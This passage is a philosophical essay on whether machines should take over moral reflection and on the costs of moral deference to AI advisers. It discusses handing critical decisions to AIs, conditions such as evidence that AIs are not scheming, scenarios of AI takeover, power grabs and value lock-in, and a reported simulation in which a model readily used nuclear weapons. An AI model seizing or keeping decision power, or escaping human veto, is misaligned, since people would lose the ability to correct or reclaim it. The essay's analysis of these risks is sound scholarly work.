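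Engineered and cultivated improvement therefore differ in degree, and one change can involve both. It matters more how well people can understand what a method is doing to them, question it and refuse it. People can do little of this with the God Machine, because nobody notices when it acts. The man with the temper is better placed, because he knows what the drug is for and can stop taking it. The drug may keep him calm for an hour, but he still has to listen to his daughter, who may tell him that his main problem is something else.

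## Could machines take over moral reflection from people?

Engineers can test a bridge against a set target, such as the load it has to carry. Moral progress is harder to engineer because it often changes the target. In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90% of the doctors he surveyed in Chicago preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues asked the same question in 1979, 97% of doctors preferred to tell them. Improving a machine by the usual standard of 1961, which was to spare patients distress, would have made it better at hiding the diagnosis.

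### A fixed target

*Bounded Morality* avoids this problem by assuming a fixed formula for the true moral value of any course of action, including all its later effects. An agent with unlimited computing power would choose the best action. Real agents have limited computing power, so they have to limit breadth (how many people and relationships they tell apart) and depth (how many steps ahead they look). An agent's regret is the true value of the best action minus the true value of the action it chose. Moral progress means reducing average regret with the same computing power.

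The paper's example is a social network of two extremists, two moderates and a connector who links them. A moderator can sanction the extremists alone or the connector as well. A sanction immediately makes a person less polarized, but it also causes resentment, which spreads through the network. The table shows how good each choice appears to moderators who look different distances ahead. Numbers closer to zero are better.

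| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the extremists and the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, which makes the long-run outcome about 0.32 worse because a well-connected person's resentment eventually spreads to everyone. A moderator who looks ten steps ahead avoids this mistake, unless they can't tell the connector from the extremists and have to treat all three the same. Many real policies fail in these ways, and machines could probably help a lot by keeping track of more people and more consequences.

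The formula never changes, though. It counts strong views as bad, whatever they are about, along with disagreement between connected people. In the Britain of 1787, the abolitionists would have been the extremists, and Thomas Clarkson, who rode from town to town, could well have been the connector. Reducing regret to zero would have meant sanctioning Olaudah Equiano. *Bounded Morality* lists learning a better formula as another possible source of progress, but sets it aside to study how agents spend their budgets.

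Yaacov (2025) argues in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* that a moral system must be able to question its goals as well as its means, and that moral weights learned from earlier cases stop applying once people understand a case differently. A model could have learned from the doctors of 1961 exactly how much honesty to give up for a patient's peace of mind. That weight would have been useless once doctors came to believe that patients had a right to know their diagnosis.

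### Engineering the process instead

Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) that designers should specify a way of finding the target, not the target itself. The machine would go through roughly four steps:

1. It studies people as they are, including what they want and how they change their minds.
2. It predicts what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.
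3. It compares these predictions and looks for wishes that agree.
4. It acts on the wishes that agree and holds back where they conflict.

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so the machine should give him box B. Yudkowsky hoped this approach would give people less reason to fight over whose values went into the machine. He also wanted the machine to require more agreement to steer humanity in a narrow direction than to rule something out.

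The first step needs a great deal of information about people. One reader doubts that this information exists, in a comment on the handoff essay on the website of its publisher, the research organization Forethought. The reader voted for Brexit, keeps meeting people who explain that vote, and says they are all wrong. A machine could ask people for their reasons, but few could give a complete account of them.

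In "On the Limits of Idealized Values" (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a deeper difficulty about the second step. There are many ways to idealize a person, and they may produce different values. Suppose a woman isn't sure how much she owes her parents. One version of her spends a century reading philosophy and concludes that being someone's daughter creates no special duties. Another spends the century nursing old people and concludes that hardly any duty is more important. Both know all the relevant facts, and each is glad that she didn't become the other. Carlsmith thinks there may be no fact about which of them speaks for the woman. If there isn't, her reflection has no single end point for a machine to find, and she has to decide what kind of person to become.

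Yudkowsky's fourth step limits the damage, because the machine would hold back where the versions disagree. But it might give no guidance on the questions people most wanted it to settle. Moral realists have another reason for doubt, since all the idealized versions of everyone could agree and still be wrong.

Tianyi Qiu and colleagues took a more practical approach in *ProgressGym* (2024), which uses historical texts to train models to follow moral change. They trained existing language models further on writing from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing eighteen models that stand in for the people of each period. A learning algorithm then moves through the centuries in order and is given three tasks. In the first, it has to keep an AI model's values up to date as the stand-ins' values change. In the second, it has to predict the next century's values from those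 of earlier centuries. In the third, the AI model also influences the stand-ins, and the algorithm has to stop the two from simply confirming each other's views.

One way to predict the next century is to extend the trend. If approval of some practice fell from 80% to 65% over one century, the algorithm would predict a fall to 50% over the next. That is better than freezing today's values, but trends can go the wrong way. The number of Africans whom European traders shipped across the Atlantic rose for most of the eighteenth century, so an algorithm that extended the trend from 1750 would have predicted more slavery. Somebody still has to judge whether a change is an improvement, because the texts don't show that. They are also a poor sample of opinion, because few people could write in 1300, and enslaved people left far less writing than their owners. And since the team started with modern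 models, its medieval versions may have kept some modern ideas.

### The case for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog would let machines do the moral philosophy themselves and act on their conclusions. In a Forethought podcast interview, the blogger leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection, but expected both instructions to eventually lead to the same outcome.

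The case for letting machines take over moral reflection rests on the virtue, ability and speed that future AIs could have. The essay suggests that Claude would already make better decisions than most presidents if it were more coherent, though its readiness to use nuclear weapons in Payne's simulated crises is a reason to be cautious about that claim. Ability matters because a world with superintelligent machines would bring hard problems that aren't purely moral, such as how to divide the resources of space without wasting them in a race to claim them. Speed matters because some threats could develop faster than any human could respond.

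Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing over most critical decisions:

1. There is strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming.
2. They are good at philosophy, want to find the moral truth and sometimes hold moral views that people don't.
3. They are willing to change their values and don't try to fix them in place.
4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
5. They are intelligent enough for the decisions they get, which for most decisions means far more intelligent than people.
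6. They have done well with smaller decisions, such as running a company, and people have spent some time making the biggest decisions in consultation with them.

Current AIs fail the fourth condition, according to the essay. The conditions make the proposal much more cautious than its title suggests. But somebody has to decide when the AIs have met them, and several conditions are hard to test.

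The urgency comes partly from *Better Futures* (2025), an essay series by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse. They argue that people concerned with the long run have worried too much about whether humanity survives and too little about how good its future will be. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it survives, will achieve only 10% of the value it could. Making survival certain would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 of the best possible value. Making the future as good as possible, with the same risk of extinction, would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 36 times as much.

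MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that one serious moral mistake could lose most of the future's value. For example, if that value were the product of ten factors and people got each one 80% right, they would achieve only about 11% of what was possible (0.8^10). They do not conclude that machines should take charge. They put more weight on keeping options open and preventing any small group from seizing power.

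Bentham's Bulldog compares three futures. The optimal world is arranged according to the right values, and the compromise world according to a compromise among reasonable moral views. In the unguided world, nobody steers by any particular moral view, much as now. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that the compromise world has less than 10% of the value of the optimal world, and that the unguided world has less than 10% of the value of the compromise world, and so less than 1% of the value of the optimal one. Bentham's Bulldog also guesses that handing moral reflection to machines, done well, would probably produce the optimal world if there are moral truths and the compromise world if there aren't, whereas keeping people in charge would lead to the unguided world. The essay gives reasons for these guesses but no calculation.

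The compromise would work like a parliament. Suppose that after ideal reflection 50% of people would be totalists, who want as much total welfare as possible. Another 30% would hold a person-affecting view, on which creating an extra happy person doesn't in itself make the world better. The other 20% would think an extra life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some critical level. The AI would then decide as if each group held seats in proportion to its size.

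The parliament is hard to reconcile with the guess that a compromise would be worth less than a tenth as much as the optimal world. If the parliament divided distant galaxies in proportion to seats, totalists would get half of them. By a totalist's standards, the compromise would then be worth about half as much as the optimal world, provided the other galaxies weren't actively bad. The guess makes more sense for someone whose view has few seats or none, or who thinks another group's galaxies would be actively bad, as a critical-level theorist might think of galaxies full of barely happy people.

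### Who certifies the philosopher?

A computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, no matter who or what wrote it, because mathematicians agree on what counts as a valid step. No program can check in this way whether the suffering of wild animals matters more than economic growth. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog accepts that this is the biggest part of the challenge, but puts the odds at maybe 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions.

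Its main argument for optimism is that people already know many things they can't verify, for instance that no leprechaun made soup in their bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished. People evolved this ability without anyone designing it, so developers who deliberately tried to build it into machines might do better. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that only checkable claims can be known. But the leprechaun example is uncontroversial, while philosophers still disagree about moral questions such as how many happy people there should be.

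One of the essay's proposals is an "escalating ladder", in which human philosophers grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the philosophers' own conclusions. Developers use the grades to make an AI that is somewhat better than the philosophers, that AI grades the next one, and so on. This could work if recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it, much as a concertgoer can recognize a better pianist than herself. A reader on Forethought's website asks why anyone should believe that, and Moorhouse, who conducted the podcast interview, doubts that repeated self-grading works as well as it needs to. Small errors could also add up. If each generation of graders had a 95% chance of passing on sound standards, those standards would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations.

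The essay takes another proposal from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving intuitions more or less weight. They would test which did best on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then ask it the moral questions. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that this might fail if ethics depends on having the right starting intuitions. The orthogonality thesis is another reason to worry, because an AI could be excellent at forecasting no matter what it valued.

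In reply to a reader, Bentham's Bulldog agreed to add a test of whether the AI correctly answers moral questions that people are already confident about. This would catch an AI that approved of torture for fun. But a slaveholding society that used the same test might have rejected an AI that could have corrected its views on slavery.

On another Forethought podcast, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptocurrency, discussed the more basic worry that people may first have to solve metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to tell whether it is going well. He also discussed whether AIs' wisdom will inevitably lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects that advanced AIs will eventually be able to do philosophy of a kind that people would endorse on reflection. He worries more that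 they may not be inclined to do it.

Bentham's Bulldog's final safeguard is agreement among different methods and models, which would be evidence that they had found the truth. The strength of that evidence depends on how independent they are, as a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 shows. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each judge picks the right one 60% of the time. With three independent judges, all three are right 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6% of the time, and exactly two are right 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 43.2% of the time. A majority is therefore right about 65% of the time, and the figure rises as more judges join.

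| Judges, each right 60% of the time | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 11 independent judges | about 75% |
| 101 independent judges | about 98% |
| 101 identical copies | 60% |

The copies always agree, so adding more of them doesn't make the majority more accurate. Real models fall between copies and independent judges. If 101 judges acted as copies on half the questions and independently on the other half, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and most of those tested lean the same way politically, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Extra judges can even make the majority less accurate. If each of 101 independent judges were right only 40% of the time, perhaps because of a widespread prejudice, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.

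### Losing the vote

Handing moral reflection to AIs would take most big decisions away from people, even if they kept control of their own lives. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs with good moral judgment would recognize if excluding people was wrong and act accordingly. The AIs could also leave the solar system to people and use only the rest of the universe for grander purposes. People already let representatives decide for them and don't let children vote, and on some views democracy is valuable only because it leads to better decisions.

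Voters can remove their representatives and children grow up, but after a handoff people could neither remove the AIs nor outgrow their control. Leaving people the solar system may be more generous than it sounds, since most people have no plans beyond it. But the deal would still depend on the AIs continuing to honor it when nobody could make them.

The essay's boldest reply is that refusing a handoff could disenfranchise far more beings than accepting one. Bostrom once estimated that there could be a quadrillion times as many digital minds as humans. If those minds were conscious, they would have a strong claim to political rights, and once they could vote, they would make nearly all the decisions. However, a society could create few digital minds, or none, without excluding anyone, because minds that were never created have no votes to lose.

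A reader commenting on the Forethought essay raises the more practical problem that states and companies could mass-produce digital citizens to vote the way they wanted, because they can control AIs much more completely than anyone can control a person. In a country with 50 million human voters, a company could outvote all of them by running 50 million and one copies of a program it controls.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, criticized the handoff argument in the essay on utilitarians that AI Frontiers published in September 2026. He imagines the public voting to limit AI's power and keep people in control. Utilitarians at an AI company might see this as a terrible loss for future machines and be tempted to release AIs capable of taking over. Hendrycks therefore calls utilitarianism's influence on the industry an "insider threat". He isn't reassured by promises to reserve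 something for humans, such as the split he attributes to Bostrom, in which AIs get 99.99% of the resources and people get 0.01%. He thinks that utilitarians who couldn't have both would choose the AIs.

Hendrycks has no evidence that anybody plans to do this, and releasing untested AIs against the public's wishes would break several of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions. But his scenario raises a real problem about consent. Bentham's Bulldog prefers a handoff to advice largely because people would ignore the advice, for instance if AIs told them to take drastic action for wild animals. So a handoff would make the most difference where machines did things people would have refused to do. People who understood this would have a reason to vote against a handoff, and a vote in favor by those who didn't would not be informed consent.

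Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept that later generations will overrule them. Rival groups might also agree to hand moral reflection over to AIs because each expects the AIs to agree with it. Those expectations could well lead to an agreement, but they can't all be right, because the groups contradict each other.

Hendrycks would prefer AIs to follow Eigenism, the theory behind the essay's advice to care about others in proportion to connection. In the forum discussion *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, one participant says the paper setting out the theory gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined. Another objects that Hendrycks rejects impartiality because of its implications, and that slave owners could have done the same. Both are good objections to Eigenism as a replacement, but people who reject it can still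 want to keep their votes.

### Conclusions that people would reject

Machines that did philosophy well might reach conclusions that most people would find horrible, such as the repugnant conclusion, which says that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller and much happier one. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have reason to do what they would want if they reflected more. A woman about to drink from a glass has reason to stop if it contains poison, even if she doesn't know it.

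The comparison is weaker than it seems, because the woman already wants to stay alive and learning about the poison only helps her do so. Moral reflection might change what she wants. Carlsmith's objection then applies, because different ways of reflecting might give her different wants. If there are independent moral truths, she may have a reason to follow them whatever she wants, but she would need some assurance that the machine had found them.

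Bentham's Bulldog has a better argument, which is that values change a great deal over long periods, and without guidance the ones that last will be those that spread most easily, whether or not they are good. The alternative, fixing today's values forever, would be as bad as if the ancient Egyptians had imposed theirs on everyone since. People's descendants will therefore have strange values whatever happens, and it would be better if careful reflection shaped them.

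This argument is persuasive against anyone who hopes to keep the morals of 2026 for a million years, but it doesn't show that the way values change is unimportant. Modern morals would have shocked a man born in 1800, but nobody made him accept them all at once. People argued about each change, tried it out and sometimes reversed it, as Americans did when they banned alcohol and then made it legal again. If a machine went through centuries of moral reflection in an afternoon, people would see only the result and couldn't turn back along the way.

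Another reader at Forethought sees a conflict between two of the essay's requirements. Before a handoff, people have to confirm that an AI is aligned with its makers' values. But if human values are seriously wrong, an AI that shares them might never discover this, and an AI that does discover it might no longer count as aligned. Designers could try to avoid the conflict by making the search for moral truth the intended value, but they would then have a hard time telling a discovery from a malfunction. Bentham's Bulldog would ask the AI, after making sure that it was good at philosophy, so the answer again depends on certification. The Forethought interview also covered a risk of caution. If people reject every AI whose conclusions seem weird, they may end up with one that never says anything new, and lock in something mediocre.

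### Power grabs and lock-in

If people were about to put machines in charge of the world, anyone who wanted power would try to control those machines. In November 2026 Stefan Torges, writing for Forethought, warned that control over sufficiently powerful AI could let one person or a small group take over. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the AIs that will govern, or laws that require powerful AIs to be virtuous. Governments could also refuse to act until models from several companies agreed on a plan, while independent investigators checked for collusion. Like the Condorcet example, this last safeguard requires the models to be independent of each other.

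In the comments on the handoff essay, Bentham's Bulldog argued that AIs controlled by a corporation presumably wouldn't be virtuous, so they wouldn't meet the conditions. The reader who had warned about digital voters replied that a corporation could make its AIs truly virtuous, wait for everyone to hand over power, and then rewrite them. Because even a virtuous AI could be altered this way, a handoff would require security at least as much as virtue, and the security would have to last as long as the handoff did.

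Value lock-in means fixing one set of values so firmly that they become very hard to correct later. MacAskill discusses an early attempt in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). During the Warring States period, Chinese philosophers of many schools competed for influence. The Qin dynasty tried to suppress its rivals' ideas and soon fell, but the Han dynasty then adopted Confucianism, which remained the official philosophy for most of the next two thousand years. Confucianism still changed a good deal in that time, because every generation of officials had to learn it afresh and some understood it differently.

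Machines could avoid that kind of change. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that digital minds could preserve a set of goals almost indefinitely. Engineers can store exact copies in many places and restore any that become corrupted, and a copy of the original mind could settle disputes about what the goals meant. If such machines also ran the police and the army, nobody else could change the goals either.

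Bentham's Bulldog would hand power only to AIs that worried about lock-in, and would like a legal process, similar to a constitutional convention, for people to take it back. The essay also points out that human control risks lock-in too, since people have kept terrible institutions going for centuries. It isn't obvious to Bentham's Bulldog why leaving power with humans, who might later hand it to AIs, is safer than giving it to AIs, who might later hand it back.

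One reason for people to delay handing power to machines is that they may not be able to take it back. If they wait a year, they lose whatever good the machines would have done in that time, but they can still hand over power later. Once they have handed it over, they can get it back only if the machines cooperate, and the machines are least certain to cooperate when people would most want the power back. Even so, a year's delay could be worse than a risky handoff if rash governments were about to fight a nuclear war.

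The obvious compromise is to let people decide with AI advice and keep a veto. In The Trajectory's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, Carlsmith takes a similar view, treating AI as a set of tools for making civilization wiser rather than a replacement for humanity. Bentham's Bulldog compares such a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The beginner would certainly make Carlsen's play worse, but she can see who wins each game, so she could quickly learn not to overrule him. Nobody can see the result of a moral decision in the same way. A veto over moral decisions is more like a train's emergency brake, which passengers have even though they drive worse than the driver.

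MacAskill and other writers have proposed that humanity should reflect for a long time before doing anything irreversible, a period they call the long reflection. Machines could presumably shorten it. Torges described a limit to this in another November 2026 essay, writing that AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming." With a machine's help, a couple can read every book on parenthood in a month, but becoming the parents of a teenager will still take them years.

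Values could also become locked in without a handoff. In "The Lock-in Hypothesis" (2025), Tianyi Qiu, Zhonghao He and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat those beliefs to users, and then learn from what the users write next. Suppose ten doctors each suspect, on weak evidence, that patients are happier not knowing they have cancer. A model learns from their notes and tells each of them that medical opinion is against telling patients. Each doctor takes this as independent support and becomes more confident, though none of them has learned anything new about patients. The next model then learns from their more confident notes.

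The team studied such loops mathematically and in simulations with language models. They also analyzed real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after new versions were released, then stayed lower. The hypothesis predicts such a drop, but this evidence is only suggestive. A new version may attract different users or change what people use ChatGPT for, and a narrower range of ideas in chatbot requests doesn't show that anyone's values have become fixed.

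If the loop is real, better reasoning inside it may not be enough to correct a shared mistake, because the missing evidence has to come from outside. In the 1960s Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, a psychiatrist in Chicago, began interviewing dying patients in front of medical students, although many of her colleagues objected. She found that most patients already knew how ill they were, whether or not a doctor had told them, and that many were relieved to talk about it.

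## What is lost if people take their moral views from machines?

Suppose somebody solved the certification problem and built a moral adviser that was right far more often than most people. Owen, a bus driver who has eaten meat all his life, asks it whether he should stop. It says he should, and he does so without asking why.

This is moral deference, which means adopting a moral view because someone else holds it, without understanding the reasons for it. Philosophers were arguing about it long before chatbots existed, usually using examples in which a person defers to a friend. *Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) starts from a case much like Owen's. Nobody minds if he takes a friend's word on whether pigs can suffer, or asks for her arguments and weighs them. But it seems odd for him to take her word that eating pigs is wrong without considering the reasons. The philosopher Bernard Williams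 found the idea of doing so ridiculous.

People may refuse to defer on moral questions because moral experts are hard to identify. Hills thinks this can't be the whole explanation, since people who refuse also think it is important to work the question out for themselves, and they could still think so even if the adviser were reliable.

### Knowing that and understanding why

Hills allows that Owen may now know that eating meat is wrong. What he lacks is moral understanding, which on her account consists largely of six abilities. If Owen understood why eating meat is wrong, he could usually:

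1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain it in his own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong from the facts that make it wrong;
4. draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as eggs from caged hens, from the facts of that case;
5. pick out the right explanation once he knows that eating meat is wrong;
6. do the same for the eggs.

People learn such abilities by practice, as they learn to swim, so the adviser can't pass them on just by stating its conclusion. Most chatbots offer reasons if asked, and a user may find them convincing. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish being convinced by reasons from deferring, which they say can prevent or even reverse a person's moral growth.

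Hills thinks understanding is valuable partly because it helps people judge new cases correctly. This reason is weaker if Owen carries a machine in his pocket, since he can ask it about the eggs too. But he has to notice a moral question before he can ask it. He might check the eggs carefully and then spend his lunch break imitating a colleague's stammer, because it never occurred to him that this could be wrong.

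Her other reason concerns what she calls morally worthy action, doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives correct change only because honesty is good for business. Hills adds one who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He means well, but he isn't responding to the fact that overcharging cheats people. She would likewise say that Owen does the right thing but that his action has no moral worth.

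McGrath (2026) similarly argues in *Skepticism about Pure Moral Deference* that someone who merely defers can't do the right thing for the reasons that make it right. Something about the animals presumably makes it right for Owen to stop eating meat, but his reason for stopping is about the adviser.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* describes a puzzle about deference that McGrath also posed for moral realists in 2011. If moral facts are like other facts, taking an expert's word for them should be as ordinary as taking a forecaster's word about rain. Her own answer lets realists keep the comparison, because it allows that Owen can get moral knowledge from an expert and says the problem is what he then acts on.

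Others explain the oddness away. Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that philosophers had chosen misleading examples. Some involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong, and what alarms us is their ignorance rather than their deference. Others involve disputed questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong, on which nobody could reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser. McGrath reports that Williamson, writing in 2025, dismissed the unease as a parochial preference for autonomy that needs therapy more than a theory. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious for the same reason as deference to a peer, someone no better placed to judge than oneself.

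The example of Owen's adviser helps to separate these explanations. If the oddness came from doubts about reliability, or from treating an equal as an authority, it should disappear once Owen knows that the machine is much better than he is at moral questions. If McGrath is right, something would still be missing. That seems correct, though the loss may be small compared with what is at stake for the pigs.

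### When deferring may be required

In *A defense of moral deference*, Enoch (2014) gives more weight to the pigs' point of view. He argues that people ought to minimize the risk of acting wrongly, other things being equal, so they sometimes ought to trust an expert when that lowers the risk. Doing so can even be admirable. Suppose Owen gets 70% of moral questions right and the adviser gets 95% right. Over a hundred decisions, he would act wrongly about thirty times by himself and about five times if he deferred. Anyone he wronged on the other twenty-five occasions could fairly object that he had put them at greater risk to practice his moral reasoning.

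Perhaps Owen should at least weigh the adviser's opinion against his own. Lange (2025) recommends something like this in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. He argues that people should treat a reliable AI's output as part of their total evidence rather than let it replace their own reasons, which also keeps them in practice at reasoning.

With the numbers above, however, weighing would seldom change what Owen did. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and Owen and the adviser make mistakes independently. The adviser is right and Owen wrong on 28.5% of questions (0.95 × 0.3), and the reverse is true on 3.5% (0.7 × 0.05), so the adviser is right in 89% of their disagreements. Owen could think hard about every question and still end up following the machine, unless he had information about the case that it lacked. Lange's approach would mainly improve his understanding.

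Enoch's argument also depends on whom a mistake harms. If the adviser wrongly tells Owen to give up meat, he misses some meals he would have enjoyed, but if it wrongly tells him that he needn't visit his father any more, his father is harmed. Minimizing the risk of wronging people therefore supports following a strict adviser more readily than a permissive one.

Enoch agrees that there is something fishy about deference. In *Moral Deference*, he argues that this is because moral judgments are tied to emotions, which respond to the particular things that are good or bad, not to the bare fact that something is good or bad. If Owen gives in and eats a sausage, he may feel guilty for breaking a rule but feel nothing about the pig.

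Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, worries about Owen's character for a related reason. As Hills explains his view, virtue requires a person's beliefs, feelings and motives to fit together, and a belief accepted on trust may be cut off from the rest. Owen could believe that eating pigs is wrong and still be unmoved when a truck full of them stops beside his bus. But Howell allows that the risk of doing wrong may almost always outweigh the value of working things out for oneself.

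Hills similarly concedes that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find a good adviser and obey, just as someone who can't stop at one glass of wine shouldn't copy a temperate person who drinks one. Her example, which comes from Karen Jones, is Peter, a man who sincerely opposed sexism but could recognize only blatant cases. Jones thought he should have believed the women who told him that certain men were sexist, even when he couldn't see why.

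So Hills and Enoch could easily agree about what Owen should eat tonight. They disagree more about whether he should be satisfied with himself afterwards. Hills points out that trusting someone may be a first step towards a better character. After a year without meat, Owen may find that the truck does bother him, much as Aristotle's boy comes to enjoy sharing his figs.

### Skills that fade

In "Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age" (2015), the philosopher Shannon Vallor warned that people may lose moral skills if technology removes the occasions to practice them, much as factory workers lost craft skills when machines took over their work. People learn to judge when to be frank, or how to comfort someone, by doing it repeatedly, and Vallor thought practical wisdom and virtue depend on such skills. For example, a son who nurses his mother learns patience partly by losing it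 and having to apologize, and he may never learn it if a robot does the nursing. Vallor didn't think this loss was inevitable, because technology could also give people new moral skills.

To show that moral deskilling will happen, she would need evidence that moral judgment weakens without use, that machines remove much of the practice, and that the rest of life doesn't make up for it. Something similar may have happened in medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. It is also much harder to measure how well a son comforts his mother than whether a doctor finds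 a growth.

To test this directly, researchers would follow people for years, give some of them a moral adviser, then take it away and see who notices that a colleague is in trouble. Owen deals with several hundred passengers a day, so he would have to delegate a great deal before he ran short of practice.

Vallor also objects to calling machines "superhuman", which she describes in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) as part of an ideology that devalues human agency and autonomy. At a conference in September 2023, she asked the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system with no empathy or capacity for conscious self-reflection could become superhuman just by solving problems faster. If people come to see moral thinking as just another task, they will think that giving it up only spares them a chore.

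That is a good reason to be careful with the word, but not to distrust the adviser's answer about pigs, since a machine that feels nothing could still be right about them. Researchers could also test her claim about the word's effects fairly cheaply, by checking whether people defer more to an adviser described as "superhuman" than to the same adviser described as "very reliable".

### Agents and recipients

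In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, John Danaher fears that people will do less of everything that calls for moral initiative. He distinguishes moral agents, who can take responsibility for what they do, from moral patients, who are owed duties but don't take charge of the moral side of their own lives. Babies are only patients, while adults are both. Danaher thinks adults can become more patient than agent, because agency is like a muscle that wastes away without exercise. He illustrates this with the film *Wall-E*, in which people on a spaceship lie in motorized chairs while robots that care about them do everything.

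Danaher argues that anything that suppresses moral agency threatens some of our civilization's foundational values, and that robots and AI will suppress it. Liberal democracies presuppose citizens who can act responsibly, and in virtue ethics a good life consists in developing traits such as courage and honesty. Chan, in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and the Crisis of Moral Passivity*, sets out the three trends behind Danaher's prediction. Machines take people's jobs, then algorithms make the legal and political decisions to which people might have turned instead. Private life remains, but there digital assistants choose for people and coax them into following through.

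Chan objects that Danaher assumes the machines will be friendly, when hostile ones would make people fight for survival rather than become passive. That objection doesn't apply to Owen's adviser, which is benevolent. Chan's better objection is that even if people are tempted to rely on machines, most of them may not give in. He cites Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about a machine that could give people any experience they wanted for the rest of their lives. Many readers say they wouldn't plug in because they want to live their own lives, and Chan expects many people to resist overbearing assistants for the same reason.

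But Nozick was asking about one enormous decision, and Owen never has to make one like that. He asks about meat, then about whether to lend his brother money, then about what to say at a funeral, and each time it is sensible to ask.

Danaher would need evidence that relying heavily on machines causes people to start and object to fewer things, because passive people might be keener on assistants in the first place. Retirement is roughly comparable to losing work. Many retired people run charities or look after grandchildren, so losing a job needn't make someone passive. But retired people still decide for themselves how to spend the day, and Danaher's third trend would change that.

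### Who answers for the decision?

Owen's choice mostly affects him and the animals. Suppose instead that a judge asks the adviser whether to keep a man in prison, and does what it recommends. The argument from responsibility focuses on what she owes the prisoner:

1. A person who suffers from a serious decision is entitled to have someone answer for it, by explaining it, listening to objections and accepting blame.
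2. Only a being capable of moral responsibility can do this.
3. Machines have no such capacity.
4. People must therefore remain in charge of serious decisions.

Pope Leo XIV has made a religious version prominent. In May 2026 he issued *Magnifica humanitas* (Vatican, 2026), an encyclical, which is a letter setting out Church teaching. He presents it as a successor to Leo XIII's teaching on the "new things" of the industrial age. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (Leo XIV, 2026), a speech to AI experts on 30 October, he quoted the encyclical's claim that AIs "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He called machines tools, not persons, and warned that granting them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave victims facing "a faceless entity". He said that some decisions must never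 be delegated, such as putting someone on a target list or in a border-control database, and urged governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

The argument can also be made on secular grounds. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias wrote of a "responsibility gap" that opens when machines learn to behave in ways their makers can't predict. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to weapons in 2007, arguing that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be blamed for the deaths it causes in war. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) considers whether an AI could lead, and raises the possibility that exercising authority requires a capacity for moral responsibility that AI systems arguably lack. It also describes the skeptics' view that a model can produce a moral judgment, and even reasons for it, without understanding or endorsing either.

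Leo XIV's conclusion is more moderate than "never delegate" suggests. He wants decisions about life, freedom and force to stay under "effective, informed and responsible human oversight", which allows the judge to consult a machine. But if all she can tell the prisoner is that the machine is usually right, her oversight isn't informed. Unlike Owen, a judge has to give her reasons, so for people in her position, the understanding that Hills treats as a moral ideal is part of the job.

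The second and third premises are open to dispute. Corporations feel nothing, but the law treats them as persons and their victims can sue them. A similar rule could make developers pay for bad advice, though the prisoner might still want somebody to admit that he shouldn't have been there.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that a future machine could be a person without having feelings. They follow John Rawls, for whom a person in the political sense needs a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good, and they argue that neither requires sentience. If they are right, it is much harder to infer from a machine's lack of experience that it can never be responsible. But they don't think today's systems qualify, and they think artificial persons would differ too much from human ones to have exactly the same rights and duties. For instance, it is hard to see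 what a prison sentence would mean for a machine with a thousand copies.

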